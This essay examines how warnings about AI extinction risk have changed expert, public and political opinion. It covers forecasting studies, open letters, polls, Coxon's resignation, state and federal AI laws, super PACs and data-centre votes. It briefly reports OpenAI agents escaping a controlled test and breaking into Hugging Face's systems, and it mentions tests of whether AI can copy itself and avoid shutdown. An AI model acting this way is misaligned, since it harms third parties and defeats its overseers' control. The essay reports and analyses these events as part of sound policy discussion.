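After four months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group's forecasts had changed much. The institute's researchers suspected that people look for evidence that confirms their view when a forecast is so distant that the result will never embarrass them.

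In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, this time choosing people because they disagreed. Sceptics and people who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. At the beginning and the end, they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
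| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Each side's estimate changed by about a fifth of its starting value. But the worried participants' estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended nearly 170 times as high. In percentage points, almost all of the change came from the worried side. Many participants also said that the project's arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates, so the debate may have had even less effect than the table suggests.

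After weeks on the question, the two sides could describe each other's arguments and mostly agreed about what would happen in the next few years. They remained apart because they took different things for granted. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before they would believe in something as extraordinary as extinction. The worried participants thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous on its face, and that anyone who called it safe should have to prove it.

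When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the gap nearly closed. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried participant 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, which is also what mainly divides Narayanan and Kapoor from the *AI 2027* forecasters. The sceptics in this study weren't complacent, because they had weighed the risk.

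The institute also asked both sides to look for cruxes, which are events that would change their estimates if they happened by a set date, usually 2030. One was independent evaluators concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected even the best cruxes to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. But a crux of this kind depends on what AI systems do, so it could still change estimates that barely moved in eight weeks of argument.

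## What changed after open letters, campaigns and incidents

In experiments, most people who read or hear a warning about AI don't change their estimate of the danger, and the rest usually change it only a little. Real-world warnings have some advantages over a paragraph in a survey. They may reach tens of millions of people, come from someone who quit a job to give them, or follow an accident that was in the news. But researchers can't randomly assign who hears them, so they have to compare records from before and after, and other things change in between.

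### Research money after the 2015 letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute addressed an open letter to AI researchers, calling for more research on making AI systems do what people want and listing suitable problems. The letter didn't mention extinction or require signatories to slow down or give anything up. Many of the researchers it addressed stood to benefit from funding for this work.

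Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* reports that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. The gift came within days of the institute's January 2015 open letter on AI. That July, the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 proposals.

According to the 2014 essay, hardly anyone was doing serious research on these questions, and a year later dozens of teams had money to do it. That is a clear change at the fourth step, action, but the letter may not have contributed much to it. Musk was an adviser to the institute and had been calling AI dangerous since 2014, so he might have given the money anyway. Scientific American also traces the warnings of Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk to an initiative of Max Tegmark's. If so, the warnings were less independent of one another than they looked.

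The number of proposals is also poor evidence that researchers believe in the danger, because a researcher can study how to verify a program without expecting a superintelligence. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2016. People who believe in the danger may do things that others think make it worse. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared what would happen if Google developed advanced AI alone, and OpenAI became one of the companies racing to build superintelligence.

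The institute's next letter, in July 2015, called for a ban on autonomous weapons and had 2,500 co-signers. Scientific American reported no result beyond United Nations discussions of a ban. A ban required rival armies to give something up, while researchers and one rich donor could do what the January letter asked by themselves without giving up much.

### The 2023 pause letter and statement on extinction

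The pause letter of March 2023 was more like the weapons letter. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but the statement didn't call for any specific action.

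Trippenbach and colleagues used worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to look for a lasting effect on the public. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the May statement came out and then fell back. They barely changed when the British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that month, but searches for "AI suicide" rose far more, and the researchers treat the smaller rise as a by-product of the larger one.

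These graphs make the lack of interest look worse than it was. Google Trends sets the highest point on a graph to 100 and scales everything else to match, rather than giving the number of searches. Suppose 200,000 people search for "AI suicide" in its busiest week, and an open letter raises searches for "AI regulation" from 1,000 a week to 2,000. Interest in regulation has doubled, but its line rises only from 0.5 to 1 and looks flat. Trippenbach and colleagues did find growing interest when they plotted "AI extinction" alone, though the growth was uneven and started from a very low base. Someone worried by the statement might also have searched for Geoffrey Hinton's name instead, or not searched at all. Still, if the letters had made millions of people permanently curious about the subject, at least one of these graphs would very likely show it.

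Polls are better evidence of belief, and the polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible. An earlier YouGov poll had asked about the pause before asking this question and had mentioned fears of "profound risks", which might have frightened people, but its results were almost the same. AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

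Concern then fell. If we read its answers in the usual order, from "very concerned" down, YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned that November. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. A broader question from Pew Research Center (2026), on how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, produced a different pattern:

| Date | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
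|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| December 2024 | | 36% |
| June 2025 | 50% | |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

General unease rose by 14 points in about eight months and stayed there, while concern about extinction declined. The rise coincides with both letters, but also with the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022 and millions of people were using by the spring. A teacher who found half her class handing in chatbot essays could become more concerned than excited without hearing of either letter. YouGov's series starts after the pause letter, so it can't be used to measure how much concern the letter caused, but it does show that concern later fell.

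Unease about AI is also distinct from distrust of the businesses that use it. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years after 2023, then slipped from 31% to 27% in 2026. It was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

### The 2025 statement and the briefings in Westminster

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The first signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and well over 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. It is hard to tell from that number whether the statement changed anyone's mind, because people who sign a petition usually agree with it already.

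Polls disagree about how much Americans' concern about AI grew between 2025 and 2026. Pew's figure rose by only two points from June 2025 to June 2026, about its margin of error. Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points from April 2025 to March 2026, when 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar rise in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.

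The statement probably had little to do with this, because YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction was already rising again by the summer, before the statement came out. Worry about jobs also grew between Quinnipiac's two polls. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People who fear for their jobs have a reason to expect more harm than good from AI, whatever they think about superintelligence.

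ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, approached British parliamentarians one at a time and asked them to sign a statement that recognised the risk of extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians in about six months and that few of them were up to date on the subject. By December 2025 more than 100 had backed the campaign, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

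A politician who signs such a statement takes a public position that opponents can cite against them, so a signature is better evidence of commitment than an anonymous answer to a pollster. If García Martínez is right that most of the people she met knew little about the risk beforehand, the briefings must at least have raised awareness. But the group chose whom to approach, and those who agreed to meet were presumably more open to persuasion than those who didn't. The two Houses of Parliament and the assemblies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had about 1,750 members between them, so 100 supporters made up roughly 6%. Supporting the statement also carried much less political risk than voting against their own party would have.

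*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, just before that summer's events. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About 25 of every 27 voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, so they had reached the second step, belief, but not the third. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since someone may care about a problem and still rank rent and health care above it. Eleven years of letters and statements may have helped persuade some of these voters that the danger was real, but had not made it a priority for them.

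### The break-in and the employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company knew at first. People regained control and nobody died, but until then campaigners had been able to describe such an event only as a possibility.

That month, leading figures in the industry signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", addressed to industry, government and society. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, the signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, co-founders of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. They wrote that people might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to take that time alone.

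The request was cautious, since the signatories wanted the option to slow down but didn't promise to use it. Still, people who hold such positions and sign such a letter have plainly thought about the risk. Their difficulty is in acting on a risk they already treat as a priority, because a company that stops by itself loses ground to its rivals and may not make anyone safer.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months, and none did. OpenAI's pause was a real change in the company's behavior, but the break-in is a much likelier cause than the letter, since a company whose agents have just hacked a third party has its own reasons to check its security. It is also easier for a company to fix a particular fault than to agree that AI development as a whole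 is going too fast.

The break-in may also have made agreement more likely. The researcher Jacob Coxon, announcing his resignation in a thread that September, wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development more workable. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread in Turkish. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave him some basis for the claim, but he was also arguing for such agreements.

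### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. According to Insider.gr, he thinks no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or all the companies slow down together. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

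Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply taken in the risks to civilisation. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the risks well but were racing to be first because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. If he is right, "complacency" describes only the OpenAI group, since the Anthropic group has weighed the danger and decided to go ahead, which he considers an arrogant gamble. He had been at Anthropic only a few months, though, and people at a large company hold many different opinions.

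Coxon's colleagues largely confirmed what he said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stressed that he was worried about future superintelligent systems and considered present models a fairly low risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, added that people in AI companies tend to become more concerned as they become more senior.

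The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times, and more than 100 million within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). These counts don't show how many people read it, since one person who scrolls past the thread twice may add two views without learning anything. The Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, in which most people said they had followed the news about a slowdown, is better evidence of awareness.

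Politicians responded unusually fast. Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected officials, most of them Democrats, had replied directly to Coxon calling for legislation. Governor J. B. Pritzker of Illinois wanted immediate action from the industry and Washington. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for companies that release uncertified models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that the thread was "highly concerning" and that AI posed a "catastrophic risk".

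Many of the 22 officials had already wanted legislation, and Cruz and Bernie Sanders were each working on bills. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for a bill he supported, which suggests he was already convinced. Even if all 22 had sat in Congress, they would have made up only 4% of its 535 members, and posting takes a politician little effort. But the thread also gave politicians who had said little about the subject a reason to speak. On the following Sunday Pete Buttigieg, a likely presidential candidate, said that "of course" AI posed a threat to humanity. The News International credits the thread with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which, if correct, means it affected support for legislation as well as what politicians said.

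On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", addressed to his own industry and to governments. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match it. This promise is more useful than most because outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive, but it doesn't oblige either company to slow down. Amodei had already signed the July letter asking for much the same thing, so the essay, published four days after Coxon's resignation, doesn't show that the resignation changed his mind.

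Two days later Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. The warnings evidently hadn't persuaded the president, the official best placed to turn them into federal policy quickly.

### The same questions before and after

Few of the pollsters who questioned Americans in September had asked them the same things before the summer. In this table, the 2023 figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*:

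| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| Opposed to an AI data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65% in March 2026 | 72% |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
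| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI does more harm or good hardly changed between the two polls, although a break-in, a resignation and several warnings of extinction came between them. This doesn't show that the events failed to make people more worried about superintelligence, because the question is about day-to-day life. Someone who became convinced in September that a superintelligence might kill everyone in 2035 could still find AI useful for writing letters, and give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March.

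The Reuters/Ipsos question covers society as a whole, and The Straits Times reports that its 39% was the highest figure since the series began in March. That was only three points higher than in August, and with about 1,280 people in each poll, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly four points. Opinion had also been getting worse before the summer. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise over the previous year works out at about one point a month, and if the Reuters/Ipsos figure was rising at the same rate, about one of its three points would have come without Coxon's influence.

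The clearest change within 2026 is in opposition to data centres, which rose by seven points, but that is mostly a local issue.

On YouGov's question, the only one in the table about extinction, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. An event that frightened people generally should have affected both groups, so party politics probably explains part of the difference. Trump calls the warnings a hoax, and most of the officials who answered Coxon were Democrats. That explanation fits YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from later in September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The rise among liberals could also have happened at any time since 2023, and some of it must have come before July, because YouGov had found concern growing in 2025.

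Other polls measured opinion after the events but have no earlier figure for comparison. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for job losses and 33% for human extinction. This is consistent with the break-in having raised concern, but people may have been just as worried about hacking in June. Americans were already afraid of AI before the summer. Marketplace reports that in Chapman University's survey of fears, conducted in April, people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism.

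There is no good repeated measure of how high a priority people give the issue. Repeating Jain's question about voters' top two issues would be ideal. AP-NORC's 35% in October can't be compared with Jain's 6%, because AP-NORC let respondents name more than two issues.

### Whether incidents and insiders did better than letters

The events of 2026 moved politicians and companies further than the earlier letters had. OpenAI's pause was short, but the 2023 letter had produced none, and Coxon got more than 20 officials to call for laws within a day. The September news raised public awareness, but the evidence that it raised belief is weak and mostly confined to one side of politics. Nobody has measured whether AI became a higher priority for the public. Yudkowsky's prediction that no event would act as a fire alarm has therefore held up better for voters than for politicians.

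A warning from inside the industry wasn't enough by itself. The heads of three leading companies signed the statement of May 2023. The News International lists Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever among the insiders who raised the alarm before Coxon, and all three were much better known than he was. Coxon's warning came two months after the break-in and eight weeks before an election, while voters were angry about data centres and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have made journalists and politicians pay more attention. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned two possible causes together when she said that safety researchers were resigning and that models were "breaking out of their labs".

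We can't separate the effect of the agents' escape from their sandbox from that of Coxon's resignation, because we don't know how Americans would have responded to either event alone. Other countries can't serve as a comparison because the news reached them too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month. Comparing Americans who followed the news with those who didn't wouldn't work either, since people who follow AI news probably differed from the rest beforehand. A pollster who had questioned the same people in June and again in September could at least see who changed their mind and ask them why.

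Even the choice of episodes favours the view that warnings work. Researchers have left AI companies with worried statements that hardly anyone read, and people don't compile before-and-after figures for those. The average effect of all resignations and open letters would surely be much smaller than Coxon's.

The size of the request seems to matter at least as much as who makes it. The January 2015 letter asked for things that Musk and a few dozen research teams were able to do, and they did them. ControlAI asked parliamentarians for a signature, and more than 100 signed. Campaigners who asked companies to stop work that their rivals would continue, or asked governments to prohibit it, got very little until an incident gave one company its own reason to act. This pattern is based on only a handful of cases, but it would explain why many people in authority can agree with a warning without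 much changing.

### Whether repeated alarms cost credibility

Critics object that each alarm makes the next one less believable. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of a text generator called GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and many researchers laughed when nothing terrible followed. The 2023 pause letter called for a halt at GPT-4, but companies went on to release far more powerful models, and humanity is still here. A voter who remembers this might reasonably ignore Coxon. Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that false alarms do harm. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false.

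The usual reply is that a warning about a probability isn't false just because the disaster hasn't happened. Suppose a voter gives equal odds to Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, and to there being no danger. A first year without catastrophe has a 99% chance of happening if he is right and a 100% chance if there is no danger, so it should lower her confidence in him from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or 49.7%. Even ten such years should lower it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47%.

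A bolder claim damages a campaigner's credibility more when it fails. If he gives an even chance of disaster by the end of next year and nothing happens, the same voter's confidence in him should drop from 50% to 33%. Coxon's remark about the end of next year is closer to this kind of claim, though he said only that things "could" be out of control. But people don't usually do this arithmetic, and may remember every warning as a firm prediction that failed.

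So far, past warnings don't seem to have made people less responsive to new ones. Concern among YouGov's respondents fell after 2023 and then rose again, and one of the latest in a long series of warnings drew the largest political response. That response might have been even larger if fewer warnings had come before it. The break-in probably helped too, because the company responsible had admitted it, so people could believe it without trusting a forecast.

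A decade without catastrophe is weak evidence against Hubinger's 10% estimate, so it would be unfair to ridicule the warning on that basis. But it is equally weak evidence against a 10% estimate that someone made up. A voter who wants to tell the two apart needs other evidence, such as how often AI systems escape the environments meant to confine them.

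## From public concern to law

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, but no state or federal law makes a company slow down. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to describe their precautions and report accidents.

### What the laws require

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 1047. Other states have followed, as Tam explains in *United States*,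 a lawyer's summary of the new rules.

| Law | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Reasonable care, a means of shutdown, yearly outside audits | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
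| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of compliance | Audits start in 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Britain | No frontier AI law | No bill before Parliament |

Illinois comes closest to the independent checks that Americans say they want, although nobody will see an audit for more than a year. SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes into its safety plan, so a company could obey the law with a fairly weak one.

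The European Commission has more power over AI companies than any American regulator. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But that power depends mainly on companies wanting European customers. Withdrawing a model from the market may also come too late if the danger starts inside the laboratory, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

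Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. It still had no bill in the autumn of 2026, so the more than 100 parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's campaign have had nothing to vote on.

### Congress and the White House before the election

Congress's clearest vote on AI was about who may regulate it. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote left states free to pass laws like SB 53 but created no safety rule. Concern about deepfakes or children's use of chatbots would have been enough reason for a senator to vote for removal.

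After the Senate refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by other means. His executive order of December 2025 set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge these laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws his administration found onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, while facing lawsuits over that law from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

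Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements for the companies themselves. In June 2026 he ordered a process that lets developers show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Some of these measures resemble what the bills in Congress would require, but the accord has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

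Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed the strictest bill. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set out its main terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy a superintelligence.
- Work on advanced AI stops until a new federal agency has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
- A company that breaks the ban faces dissolution, and a person faces up to 20 years in prison.
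- The United States seeks agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower standard than outperforming people at essentially everything, and a lawyer could argue that models already on sale meet it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill's wider criteria, which include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents have done the latter. Sanders and Casar may well want to cover existing models, but voters who support banning a future superintelligence don't necessarily support banning current chatbots.

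Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far less. The day before Sanders and Casar announced the bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He seems to have meant AI in general. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

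### Congress since the election

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The winners don't take office until January, when every bill the old Congress hasn't passed will expire, so the sponsors of the superintelligence ban will have to start again.

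By the start of December Congress had still enacted no law on the safety of advanced AI, but more than two dozen representatives from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate whenever an AI system malfunctions. Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on safety audits that she had introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her new version adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes. Democrats also disagreed over whether to create a special committee on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take over part of their committees' jurisdiction.

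On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The three had no bill text yet and were still asking experts for advice.

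Congress moved faster on two related measures, neither of which would require American laboratories to test their models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China.

### Super PACs in the midterms

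Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, whose major backers include Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

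Reports of what the two networks spent vary by a factor of more than two:

| Reported spending | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from federal filings | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, by an independent tracker | Stan |
| At least $54 million and over $63 million | Leading the Future, and Public First by its own count | NDTV Profit |

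The last row adds up to at least $117 million. The totals differ partly because Sledge published five days before the election and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, published two days after it. The tracker that Stan cites also leaves out state contests, such as the race for governor of Florida, in which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Public First's own total may include staff, polling and other expenses that never appear in a federal filing as spending for or against a candidate. Even the highest total is far below the more than $445 million that Musk spent on the same election, according to NDTV Profit.

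The most expensive contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the result isn't a clear case of the industry punishing a legislator for regulating AI, because his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future and the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If that's right, the attacks may have made him better known. But Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and Public First's spending would also have raised Bores's profile.

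The victory cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

This caution makes their success rates nearly useless as evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won (85%). Public First backed 17, and 10 won (59%). But Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. In South Carolina, where it took a risk, it spent over $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters may not have known that the money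 was connected to AI, since the two networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

The election did bring people who have written AI laws into Congress. With Public First's help, Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original AI act, won one in Colorado. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. They are a handful among 535 members, but unlike most of their colleagues, they know how to draft a bill on the subject.

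### The exit poll and the data-centre measures

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% does not establish a mandate to regulate AI, because voters can have several major concerns. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. NBC also asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so a voter whose electricity bill had doubled and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have answered "crucial".

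The ballot measures were only about data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures to restrict them went before voters in 10 states, and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned construction or suspended it temporarily. Others limited energy use, required a public vote before construction, or only advised officials to act.

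Other reports give 33 or 43 victories instead of 40. The lowest figure comes from a tracker on election night, before officials had counted the votes on about a dozen measures. That tracker must also have used a longer list, with about 45 measures rather than 41. Which measures to include is partly a matter of judgement. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, and the Harwood measure would have added reviews for many kinds of industrial projects. By any of these counts, the industry lost nearly every vote. However, 21 of the 41 votes were in Ohio, and the votes were local, so they can't show what a whole state would have chosen.

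The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 Americans in August about data centres in their communities, and 65% were opposed. In their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them dislike the companies for reasons unrelated to losing control of a machine. Most opponents, then, were probably worried about water, noise or bills.

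### Why fewer data centres might not prevent superintelligence

Some campaigners might not mind why people oppose data centres, so long as the opposition slows AI down. Training and running advanced models takes enormous computing power, so a law that limited this power everywhere could delay superintelligence, but a town can't pass such a law. If voters in one Ohio township ban a data centre, the developer can look for land in another, and analysts cited by The Free Press Journal expect projects to move to other states. Companies can also build abroad, though Trump has threatened to penalise those that do.

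A ban on construction also leaves existing data centres running, including those where companies train their current models. If researchers find ways to train better models with the same chips, capability will keep rising without new buildings. A laboratory can shift chips from serving customers to research, so a shortage might hurt ordinary users before it slowed the work that worries people most.

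Whole states could have more effect. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. If the country's capacity would otherwise double every year, and the moratorium removed a quarter of the total with no replacement elsewhere, capacity would be about five months behind (2^(−5/12) ≈ 0.75). The delay could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer, but the moratorium wouldn't itself make anyone do that.

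### Explanations for the gap

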